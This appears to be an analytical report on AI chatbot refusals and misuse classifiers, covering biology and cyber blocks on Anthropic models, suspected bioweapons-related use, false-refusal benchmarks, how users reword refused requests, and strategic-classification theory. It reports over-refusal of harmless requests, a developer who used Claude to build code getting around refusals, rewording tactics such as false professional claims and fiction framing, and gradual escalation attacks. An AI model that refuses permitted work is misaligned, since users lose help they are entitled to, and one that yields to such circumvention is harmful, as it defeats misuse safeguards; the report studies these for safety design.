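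Anthropic could have kept Fable back until it had a better classifier, but it estimates that this would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone. Biologists still had the older models, so those who were blocked were no worse off than before the launch. This is a good argument for a temporary block, but it weakens the longer the block lasts, because biologists fall behind people in other fields who can use the better model.

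In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained it. In the company's tests, Fable then passed about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. It could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give doctors and nurses more support. It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research or drug development.

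The size of the fall shows how many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. In July, a user who reworded a question about a blood test to get an answer from Fable was seeking something Anthropic decided to allow a few weeks later. An overseer who treated the second attempt as hostile would have been punishing the user for the classifier's faults.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a new version on 9 November, again with cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Blocks fell again. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early tests, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If nearly all blocks belonged to one of these two groups, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's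 blocks must have concerned cybersecurity. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, writing exploits and most biology research tasks.

Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. That may be true, but counting blocks can't confirm it. Attackers are rare, so nearly all of the requests that are no longer blocked would be harmless even if the safeguards had weakened, and a handful of missed attacks wouldn't visibly change the total. To test whether the classifier still stops dangerous requests, people have to try to get them through.

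### Suspected weapons research

Some people trying to get biology answers do have worrying projects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. All five involved models weaker than Fable.

In the first case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter how the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spreads and escapes immunity, which could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but the application placed the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developer knew that these customers disliked refusals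 and used Claude to write code to get around them, describing the task as a fix for "over-refusal". A developer whose honest customers were repeatedly blocked by the safety margin could well have used the same word.

The second researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic estimates that Claude gave mainly clerical help. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project focused on weakening a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

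The last two cases involved venoms and toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and software for improving them, stating that the aim was to find painkillers and other medicines. Some of the molecules could also be starting points for paralysing agents. A month earlier, Anthropic had cited captopril to show why medicine needs research on venom. The classifiers largely let both projects through, as Anthropic intended, because it had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons.

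Anthropic calls the people involved in these cases working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withholds their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them in danger, but this also prevents outsiders from checking its judgment. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, is less cautious in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, where he calls the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Weber may be right, but Anthropic's published evidence shows research with dangerous uses and worrying connections, not a decision to build a weapon.

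Anthropic argues that an open statement of malice usually comes from an unsophisticated actor, because a capable one can make each request look like ordinary science. A capable actor's researchers may not know what their work is for. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. If one of those scientists had asked a chatbot for help, there would have been no malice to detect, even with perfect knowledge of that person's intentions.

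Anthropic also treats concealment as a warning sign, and the researchers or their suppliers hid where they were. But Anthropic bars whole countries, so any scientist there who wants to use Claude has to evade the restriction, whatever their field. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects and judged most to be ordinary civilian science. A hidden location is therefore weak evidence of weapons work. The researcher in the fifth case gave better grounds for suspicion by telling Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. Even so, scientists sometimes withhold such details to protect unpublished work from rivals.

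Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions, which it could establish without deciding what either researcher intended. It concludes that no classifier can reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that it should offer its strongest biology capabilities only to verified users. Verification also has limits, because the bird flu researcher appeared to work at a credible institution, and most of Biopreparat's scientists could have said sincerely that their research was defensive.

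## People who reword a request after a chatbot refuses

A misuse classifier blocks a request without seeking more information about it. When the chatbot itself refuses, it can ask a question, give part of an answer, or read the user's next message alongside the first. Both kinds of refusal are common. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent Claude Opus 5 7,664 prompts from public test sets, most of them harmless. Anthropic's classifier blocked 794 of the 7,664, and the model itself refused 790.

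### Five ways to reword a question

Suppose a man looks after his 80-year-old mother, who takes liquid morphine for pain. He notices that the bottle is emptier than it should be. He types, "How much morphine would kill an 80-year-old woman?" and the chatbot refuses. The refusal is understandable, because a poisoner or someone considering suicide could send the same words. He now has several ways to try again.

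He might write, "My mother is 80 and takes morphine for pain. I think she's had her evening dose twice. What signs should I look for, and who should I call?" Here he explains who is at risk and what has happened, and he asks for warning signs and a phone number instead of the lethal amount he asked for at first. Those are of little use to a poisoner, so the model can safely answer even if he invented the story.

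A user might also write, "I'm a nurse. How much morphine would kill an 80-year-old woman?" This adds a claim that the model can't check, and still asks for the lethal amount. The claim is evidence of honesty only if honest people are more likely to make it than dishonest ones. If half of the honest people who try again say they work in medicine, and a quarter of the dishonest ones do, the claim doubles the odds that the user is honest. Once dishonest people learn that the claim works, they will make it just as often, and it will no longer be evidence of honesty.

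In a third version, he asks, "How much morphine would be too much for an 80-year-old woman?" He has replaced only the alarming word. He may have chosen that word carelessly, but a poisoner would make the same change.

| Rewording | What it adds | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying the purpose | The situation, and what kind of answer would help | Nothing |
| Stating a profession | A claim the model can't check | Nothing |
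| Softening a word | Very little | A possible warning sign |
| Splitting the task | Sometimes detail about each part | The connection between the parts |
| Disguising the request | Nothing | The real subject or purpose |

Splitting a request is harder to judge than it looks in the table, because people naturally ask one thing at a time. The carer might ask how strong the medicine is, then what a normal dose would be, then how age affects the dose. The model can put these questions together when they are in one conversation, but it usually can't when they are spread over several.

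Disguising the question, such as by presenting it as part of a novel, would probably hurt the carer, because a model that treats the patient as fictional may not tell him to call an ambulance. But disguise doesn't prove bad intent. Many harmless video creators disguise ordinary words because they think those words will get them into trouble, and the carer could easily come to believe the same after a chatbot refuses a question about his mother.

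### How often chatbots refuse harmless requests

Researchers measure false refusals with sets of requests that look dangerous but aren't. An, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built one such set, PHTest, in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*. They used software to search for natural-sounding prompts that openly available models were likely to refuse, then sorted the results by hand. They kept 3,260 prompts and labelled 2,069 harmless. The other 1,191 were controversial, often because a sizeable minority of the people asking might mean harm. Refusing a controversial prompt can be a reasonable policy, but An and colleagues call refusing a harmless one a bug.

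Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a newer and harder set, *FalseReject*. They had one language model write requests that looked harmful while another tried to judge whether they were. They kept a request only if at least one model from a pool refused it. Human annotators then checked a test set of about 1,100 requests. In the first round of tests, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer than half of them.

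Jordan ran both sets on six newer models in August 2026. The table shows how often each model wrote a refusal.

| Model | PHTest, harmless | PHTest, controversial | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.6% | 4.4% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.7% | 5.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.3% | 10.2% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8% | 8.4% | 27.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.7% | 20.1% | 45.2% |

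False refusals on PHTest, the older set, have become rare. In 2024, An and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet refused 34% of the harmless prompts and Claude 2.1 refused 70%. But the table leaves out prompts that classifiers blocked. Counting them raises Opus 5's refusal rate from 1.5% to 4.8% on the harmless PHTest prompts and from 15.7% to 28.7% on FalseReject.

Neither set shows how often ordinary users meet a false refusal, because the researchers chose prompts that had already made some model refuse. The FalseReject figures need particular care, because a model that holds back until it has more context isn't always making a mistake. The annotators kept requests that a chatbot could safely answer given enough context, but the test doesn't supply that context.

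The rates are lower for ordinary text. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues, and also ran the passages through OpenAI's moderation software. These systems refused or flagged between 1.2% and 3.9% of the material. They repeated the test every two weeks and found unannounced changes. In September 2025, for example, GPT-5 began to refuse passages about medication abortion. A user who got an answer about this in August would have had good reason to think the new refusal was a glitch and to try again.

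Small changes in wording can affect whether a chatbot refuses far more than they should. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a test in which models chose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In one harmless version, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the certain outcome came first. The refusals came with a code but no reason. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused between 42% and 62% of attempts at 12 harmless biology prompts, depending on how the researchers framed them. Someone who gets an answer after reordering a sentence may only have avoided a mistaken refusal.

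### What happens when people try again

Repeating a refused request unchanged seldom helps. Jordan took the harmless prompts each model had refused and sent them to that model four more times. Depending on the model, between 2% and 15% of these prompts got a mixture of answers and refusals. With the most generous counting of borderline replies, the range is 22% to 35%.

Asking for something different works much better. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, and had a model rewrite each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. The chatbots answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four tries. Jordan would have expected about 29 if rewriting had made no difference. The carer who moved from asking about a lethal dose to asking about warning signs made the same kind of change. Jordan did not test new wording while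 keeping the thing requested the same, so the new wording may have contributed a little. Still, most of these users would not have evaded anything, because the chatbot gave them an explanation and withheld the instructions.

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 chatbots over whole conversations. They began with 398 requests that looked harmful and gave each an innocent purpose. In one, a user taking a marketing course asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media. A language model then played the user for several more messages, following a script that specified whether to explain the purpose, reword the request or complain about the refusal. For each request, the researchers scored the chatbots against a checklist of about 18 things an innocent user would need to know. A separate model rated how harmful each answer was.

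| Model | Needs met by the first answer | Needs met after follow-ups that gave no purpose | Needs met after follow-ups that gave one | Harmful first answers | Conversations with a harmful answer after the user gave a purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 29% | 50% | 8% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 31% | 57% | 18% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31% | 50% | 75% | 9% | 65% |
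| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 43% | 65% | 4% | 22% |

Explaining the purpose helped with every model, but it also led to more harmful answers. Part of that increase arose because the conversations averaged four answers, which gave them more chances to include a harmful one than a single answer has. The differences between models are harder to explain this way. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave honest users much more help with only a small rise in harmful answers, while Qwen3-Next gave nearly everyone more help, harmful or not.

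The usefulness of the next answer also depended on how users explained themselves. It was 16 percentage points above the model's average when users gave only their purpose, and 15 points above when they repeated the request with the purpose attached, but repeating the request raised harmfulness more than twice as much. When users reworded the request without adding information, or argued with the refusal, usefulness was 7 points below average. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues also found very unhelpful answers after messages such as "I see, okay", and suggest that models treat a pause as suspicious. A simpler explanation is that such messages contain no request.

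All the simulated users were innocent, so the experiment can't show whether the models distinguish a true explanation from a false one. An attacker could have typed the same sentence about a marketing course. The experiment does show that an honest user gets little help from a chatbot that ignores explanations, and that a chatbot can take explanations into account without granting every request.

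### Judging the answer instead of the user

If a chatbot can't tell an honest explanation from a false one, it can try to give an answer that would be acceptable either way. OpenAI adopted this approach in August 2025, under the heading "From hard refusals to safe-completions". Earlier training had largely taught its models to classify the request and then either answer or refuse. The newer training scores the answer, and penalizes unsafe content more heavily the more dangerous it is. Among safe answers, the model earns more reward for being helpful, which can include explaining a refusal and offering an alternative. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes safe completions as meeting the user's underlying need without the harmful details.

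Under this approach the carer should get useful help even with his first, badly worded question. The model can leave out the lethal amount, list the signs of an overdose and tell him to call the emergency services at once if he thinks his mother has taken too much. That answer also suits someone at risk of suicide, particularly if it includes a crisis line. Rewording also helps an attacker less, because a new story doesn't make the same dangerous detail safe to give.

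Giving a general answer works less well when the user needs only the dangerous detail. An engineer who asks where a bank's login page is weak can't do much with a general account of login security. Unless the model's response takes into account who is likely to be asking, honest engineers won't get the answer they need.

People do seem to prefer a partial answer to none. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to judge 3,840 pairs of questions and chatbot answers, eight each. Participants read a question along with an innocent or malicious reason for asking it, then saw one of five responses:

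- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal with an offer of related help
- a partial answer, giving general information but nothing the user could act on
- a full answer.

People liked full answers best, whatever motive the user was assigned. Partial answers came second, reducing negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Overall, the assigned motive made almost no difference.

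The study is good evidence of how refusals feel, but not of what people do next. Participants were playing a role, saw answers written in advance and couldn't reply, so the study can't show whether a partial answer stops people from rewording. The researchers also defined a partial answer as one that is deliberately vague and seems cooperative but doesn't say that anything has been left out. A carer who gets such an answer may think he has been told everything important. A chatbot could avoid this by giving the general information and saying that it has left out exact amounts, though participants might have liked that less.

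Partial answers are still unusual. When Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, 4% of the responses were partial answers and 17% were full ones. Most models usually refused by calling the request harmful or wrong, rather than by citing a company rule or giving no reason. A poisoner may deserve that reply, but the carer gets an accusation at a bad moment and doesn't learn what information would help.

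### What the companies tell their models about intent

*Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first version of OpenAI's instructions on model behaviour in 2024. That version includes a request about shoplifting worded in two ways. If a user asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting, the model should refuse. If a user claims to run a small shop and asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, the model should list some. OpenAI accepts that a thief could use the list, but calls this "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior", which it can deal with by acting against the user's account.

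That division of labour is defensible for shoplifting, where the methods are widely known and a shop loses some stock if the model makes a mistake, but it would be a poor rule for nerve agents, because closing an account afterwards doesn't undo an attack. Later versions take more account of context. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) recognises that a request may look innocent alone but not when the rest of the conversation reveals an illegal aim. OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false or unsupported premises and the limits of what models can do, not how to read a user's intent.

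Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, says that Claude usually can't verify who is writing. The version published in January 2026 suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the help, because the help is so dangerous, but it can agree to others even if most senders mean badly, because they could do little harm. When someone asks about the maximum dose of a medicine, Claude may give more leeway if it has good evidence that the person is a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes pose as professionals to get past its safeguards.

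Both companies give some weight to unverified claims, and both treat a stated bad purpose as a reason to refuse help that would otherwise be fine. Anthropic's exercise is more useful for second attempts because it shows what a rewording changes. People who ask how much morphine would kill an old woman are a mixed group, while those who ask for signs of an overdose after a double dose are nearly all worried relatives, and the few who aren't learn little that could hurt anyone. If the carer only adds "I'm a nurse" to the first question, the group hardly changes and the answer is just as dangerous.

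### Whether caution should grow with each attempt

A chatbot could treat every further attempt as a reason for more suspicion. How sensible this is depends partly on how many people who reword a request are harmless, which none of these experiments measures. Jordan used test prompts; Zheng, Morgan and colleagues simulated their users; and participants in the 2025 survey couldn't reply. *Analyzing and Simulating User Utterance Reformulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2022) found that real people who weren't getting what they wanted from chatbots that recommend products or films tended to rephrase first and simplify later. These people had no safeguard to evade, so rewording is at least a normal reaction to an unhelpful machine. AI companies could learn more by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations that continued after the companies' chatbots refused a request.

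Growing caution is justified partly because repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If a model refuses a dangerous request nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting an answer. Jordan also cites research in which attackers who moved gradually from innocent requests to harmful ones succeeded 84% to 94% of the time on average. A model that judged each message separately would miss this shift, and it would also miss a harmful task that someone had split into harmless-looking parts.

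But a second attempt after a refusal is weak evidence of an attack when attackers are rare, as the example of the invented AI service showed. Growing suspicion also affects honest users more than attackers. An attacker who knows about it can open a new conversation with a clean record. The carer is more likely to stay in the same conversation and explain himself, and the chatbot would be more suspicious each time he did.

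Some models become less helpful after refusing a request, even when the next question is unrelated. Jordan asked nine models for mildly critical opinions, such as which institution of a given type was worst at admitting its mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 31% of these questions when they came first, but only 0.3% after it had refused an extreme request on another topic. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 26% to 0.3%, while Claude Opus 5 rose from 27% to 44%. A safety policy seems unlikely to explain these changes, since the questions were the same throughout and the answer rates moved in opposite directions.

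Firm refusals can also provoke behaviour that looks hostile. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that repeating the same refusal word for word leads to a dead end, where users escalate or leave. An overseer who later read the log would see an angry person making repeated demands, and might not notice that the chatbot had never said what was wrong. A hard first refusal also seems to add little safety. In simulated conversations by Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, those that began with a complete refusal ended up about as harmful as those that began with a helpful answer, once the user had explained the purpose.

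A better rule is to judge a reworded request by what has changed since the last attempt and give little weight to the number of attempts. If the request moves towards something less dangerous, as the carer's does, the chatbot should be less cautious. If the user claims to be a nurse, then a novelist, then a worried son, but keeps asking for the same lethal amount, the chatbot has good reason to be more cautious. When it can't tell which is happening, it can ask, "Has someone taken too much?" The carer can answer that easily, and a poisoner who falsely says yes will be given the number for an ambulance instead of the lethal amount.

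## What mathematical models of gaming can and cannot identify

Strategic classification is the mathematical study of classifiers whose subjects change their behaviour in response. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces the standard model with the example of a school. Children from homes with many books tend to do well, so a school might use the number of books to decide whom to admit. But books are cheap, and parents who hear about the rule can buy many that nobody reads.

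Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between two players, called Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant starts with features x and can change them to y at a cost of c(x, y), so he picks the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y). Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so he makes a change only if it wins acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury knows the costs, so she can predict his response. She looks for the classifier whose decisions on people's changed features best match what they deserved on their original ones.

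When the cost of a change is just the difference in price between two states, as with books, Hardt and colleagues can efficiently compute a nearly optimal classifier. For costs in general the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They also tested their approach on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming. The costs they assumed there reflect the fact that some changes defeat an attacker's purpose, as when a spammer removes the link to a malicious site.

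### When only qualified people alter their scores

Suppose 1,000 people apply for something, and their true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Anyone with a true score of 0.5 or more is qualified. With some effort, anyone can raise their score by up to 0.2 without becoming more or less qualified. If the designer publishes a bar of 0.5, the 200 unqualified people between 0.3 and 0.5 raise their scores and get in. A designer who expects this sets the bar at 0.7. Then nobody with a true score below 0.5 can reach it, but the 200 qualified people between 0.5 and 0.7 have to raise their scores to get in.

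| Published bar | Unqualified people who pass | People who alter a score and pass | Qualified share of those who alter and pass | Average rise a qualified person needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 200 | 100% | 0.04 |

People behave the same way under all three bars, with 200 of them raising their scores by up to 0.2 and passing. Whether they deserve to pass depends entirely on where the designer set the bar.

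With the bar at 0.7, the system makes no mistakes. Suppose a new manager, who doesn't know why the bar is so high, buys a perfect detector of altered scores and bans everyone it flags who would otherwise have passed. The ban removes 200 of the 500 qualified people and no unqualified people. With a bar of 0.5, the same detector would have been very useful, because it would have caught only unqualified people. So before punishing alterations, an overseer needs to know how far the system already allows for them.

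Real populations vary more than this. If one person in ten knew a trick worth 0.3, ten unqualified people between 0.4 and 0.5 would also pass the 0.7 bar, but about 95% of those who altered their scores and passed would still be qualified. Many platforms, however, have never raised their bar to allow for gaming. They are closer to the top row of the table, where an altered score is a good reason for suspicion.

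Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give a similar example, in which people need 50 points to be qualified and the designer publishes a bar of 52. They point out that the extra effort of qualified people is entirely a result of gaming. Each extra point takes effort equal to a third of the value of acceptance. As a remedy, they propose a lottery that accepts everyone with 51 points or more, two-thirds of those with 50 and one-third of those with 49. An extra point would then add at most one-third to anyone's probability of acceptance, which is worth no more than the effort, so nobody would gain by altering a score.

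The lottery makes a few mistakes near the cutoff, and it can give identical applicants different outcomes, which the law may forbid. Braverman and Garg show that it is also unstable. Once nobody alters a score, the designer can do better by quietly accepting everyone with 50 points and nobody with less, and people who expect that will start altering their scores again.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden as the average cost that qualified people would have to bear to be accepted. The last column of the table measures it in points. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, a designer who gains accuracy by accounting for gaming always increases the social burden. In the invented example, moving the bar from 0.5 to 0.6 prevents 100 wrong acceptances and raises the social burden by 0.01 points. Moving it to 0.7 prevents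 another 100 but adds a further 0.03 points. A designer who cared about qualified people's effort might well choose a bar between 0.5 and 0.7, which is roughly what Milli and colleagues recommend.

The burden can also fall unevenly. If some people can add only 0.1 to their scores, perhaps because they have less time or money, a bar of 0.7 shuts out those who start between 0.5 and 0.6, though they are as qualified as others who get in. Milli and colleagues show that the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups can widen as the institution becomes more accurate, and illustrate this with American credit scores.

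### Gaming, improving and correcting a mistake

In the model of Hardt and colleagues, nobody can become more qualified, so every change is a manipulation. This is wrong for a student who responds to an exam by studying. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish improvement from gaming by what a change causes. Improvement changes both the classifier's decision and the quality it is meant to predict, while gaming changes only the decision.

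One example is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. Applicants who hear of this start contributing more. They are improving if contributing makes people better programmers, and gaming if good programmers merely happen to contribute more, but they write the same code in either case. An observer can't tell which by watching the applicants, because the answer depends on how people learn to program.

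Designing a rule that rewards only improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what. Miller and colleagues prove this by showing that anyone who can reliably design such rules could also use them to identify causes. Checking whether a rule uses causes or mere signs isn't enough to tell whether it encourages improvement, because people may improve in order to produce the sign. A score on a programming test doesn't make anyone a better programmer, but if cheating is difficult, the easiest way to raise the score may be to learn programming.

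People who work around a system's mistake don't fit this scheme well. A sex educator who respells a word to keep a permitted video up changes the system's decision but not whether the video complies with the rules. Miller and colleagues' definition counts this as gaming, in the same category as an attic full of unread books. They acknowledge that calling something gaming usually expresses a moral judgement from the system operator's point of view, and cite Ziewitz's study of search consultants. But their definitions have no separate category for people who are responding to a system's mistake.

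*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) does provide one. It considers people who change something to be accepted by a classifier that would otherwise reject them. There are four cases, depending on whether a person is qualified before the change and whether they are qualified after it. Most of the examples in the table are things creators and students do.

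| Before the change | After the change | Name in Góis and colleagues | Effect on accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | Qualified | Improvement | None | An applicant learns to program and passes a hiring test |
| Qualified | Qualified | Wasted effort | Rises | A sex educator respells a word, and a permitted video stays up |
| Unqualified | Unqualified | Gaming | Falls | A weak student's parents buy unread books, and the school admits the child |
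| Qualified | Unqualified | Reversed incentive | None | A student whose own essay set off a detector puts it through an AI humanizer |

"Wasted effort" fairly describes what the educator had to do but poorly describes the result, because the educator gets the right decision and the platform's accuracy rises. A platform that blocks this workaround without fixing the mistake becomes less accurate. The last row is stranger because the humanizer turns an innocent student's essay into AI-written text.

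To use the table, an overseer has to know who was qualified to begin with, which is usually what the overseer was trying to find out. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have, so it has no record of the mistaken refusals that its applicants might be correcting.

An example from Góis and colleagues, put here in terms of a loan, shows how closely correction and improvement can resemble each other. Suppose repayment depends on income, measured on a scale from −1 to 1, and on a hidden advantage that half the population has. People with the advantage repay if their income is at least −0.5, and the rest repay if it is at least 0. Everyone can genuinely raise their income by up to 0.5. If the bank requires an income of 0, a quarter of the population raises its income to 0, and every lending decision is correct. Half of those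 who moved could not have repaid before, so they have improved. The other half would have repaid anyway and have only met the bank's requirement. The two groups had the same range of incomes before the change and have the same income after it.

The bank does well here because it judges people by a feature that affects repayment. Góis and colleagues compare this with the rule that would be most accurate if nobody changed their behavior in response. That rule also uses a feature that is only associated with repayment, which people can change without becoming more likely to repay. When they do, about 16% of the whole population gets a loan and can't repay it. So a designer who knows which features affect the outcome can make most workarounds harmless without identifying anyone's motive.

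Few designers know the causes that well, and even those who do may find the best criteria hard to compute. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) considers people who can both game the criteria and improve, and proves that it is NP-hard to choose the criteria that accept as many deserving people as possible while accepting no undeserving ones.

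### What checking adds

A designer who can only adjust the score has few good options when faking is easy. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, say that earlier work had shown a "fundamental inability" to escape the problem through classifier design alone. Their model has several stages of increasing difficulty and reward. A designer could also check some of what people claim, as lenders and tax authorities do.

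*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds such checks to the standard model. In its example, a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, who loses 1 if the lender catches a false claim, so being caught is 2 worse than getting the loan. Earning a credential costs the applicant 0.6, and inventing some savings costs 0.2. If the lender catches 5% of false claims, lying costs 0.3 on average (0.2 plus 5% of 2), so the applicant lies. If the lender catches 40%, lying costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential. Only the lender's checking differs between the two cases, so whether people game a system is weak evidence about their character.

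The applicant stops lying once the lender catches 20% of false claims, because lying then costs as much as the credential. Raising the rate to 40% would not change this applicant's behaviour, but it would double the number of honest applicants flagged, because wrong flags rise in proportion to checking in the part of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model that allows for mistakes. They conclude that the right amount of checking is the least that removes the reason to cheat.

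A lender could get the same deterrence by catching only 4% of false claims and making the loss five times as large. An honest applicant would then be less likely to face a false accusation but would lose far more if it happened. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers harsh penalties with little checking, because checks cost money. Someone who counted that harm would check more and punish less. Platforms therefore have an incentive to use permanent bans to save money at their users' expense, though not every platform that uses them is necessarily doing so.

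Whether people who altered their scores pass a check depends on what it looks for. In the invented example with a bar of 0.7, a check that recovered true scores would clear all 200 people who had altered theirs, and the designer could then lower the bar to 0.5 so that they no longer needed to. A check that found only signs of alteration would count against all 200. A video platform can likewise check whether a video breaks its rules or whether the caption contains a respelled word.

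*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models institutions and applicants that keep adjusting to each other. Good applicants can put effort into looking even better or do nothing, while bad ones can either improve or fake. When moderate institutions can't detect faking, the model tends to end with strict institutions, good applicants who all make the effort to adapt, and bad applicants who all fake and are rejected. As in the invented example, everyone who changes something and gets in was already qualified. If moderate institutions can detect faking perfectly, 96% of the starting points that Couto and colleagues tried lead to a much better result, in which institutions stay moderate, good applicants do nothing and bad ones improve. The researchers acknowledge that perfect detection is a demanding assumption.

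### Secret rules and misread rules

In the standard model, people know the rule. Platforms often hide it to discourage gaming, but Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy "is not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from decisions. In Germany, for example, volunteers pooled their data to try to reconstruct the secret formula behind the SCHUFA credit score.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when people respond to their guess of a classifier's rule. It defines the price of opacity as the classifier's error rate when people respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the published rule. Its main finding is that a small mistake in the guess can cause many wrong decisions.

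To see why, suppose the bar in the invented example stays at 0.7 but is secret, and people have concluded from their friends' results that it is 0.68. This is a good guess, since it would misclassify only 20 of the 1,000 people at their current scores. But nobody raises their score more than seems necessary, so everyone who starts between 0.5 and 0.68 stops at 0.68 and fails. People between 0.68 and 0.7 think they are already safe, so they do nothing and fail too. The system now turns away all 200 of the qualified people who needed to raise their scores, and its error rate rises from zero to 20%.

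A guess of 0.72 would do much less damage. The 20 people between 0.5 and 0.52 would give up, and everyone else who was qualified would pass. People who depend on a hidden rule therefore have good reason to do more than it seems to require. That may be part of why Chinese film narrators disguise so many words that commercial checkers don't flag.

Secrecy can also help the designer, and Ghalme and colleagues accept that the "price of opacity" is sometimes negative. Suppose the designer has made no allowance for gaming and keeps a bar of 0.5 secret, while people believe it is 0.48. Unqualified people who game the system raise their scores only to 0.48, so it rejects them and makes no mistakes. If the bar were published, 200 unqualified people would get in. This is the best argument for hiding a rule, but the benefit is unlikely to last because people who fail at 0.48 will try 0.5 next.

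Hidden rules also favour people who know others in the same position. In an experiment with data on loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy could disproportionately harm people with few social connections, who had fewer decisions to learn from. New YouTube creators may have had a similar disadvantage, because the best-informed groups often kept them out.

Even a published rule won't help people who misread it. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, model people who misjudge how much each feature counts. Some change their features although the system would have accepted them anyway, and others work hard on the wrong feature and are rejected. Some do nothing because they wrongly believe they are sure to be accepted or have no chance. The institution can gain from this confusion because confused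 people are worse at gaming, but it can also lose if the confusion keeps out more qualified people than unqualified ones.

Ebrahimi and colleagues then tested 100 Americans. Each participant advised a relative on how to divide ten hours of preparation among parts of a college application, such as the résumé and the interview. A bar chart accurately showed how much each part counted. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each further hour by 1.

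| What the chart showed | Participants | Participants who found the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, equal weight | 27 | 21 |
| Four parts, equal weight | 25 | 14 |
| Two parts, unequal weight | 24 | 5 |
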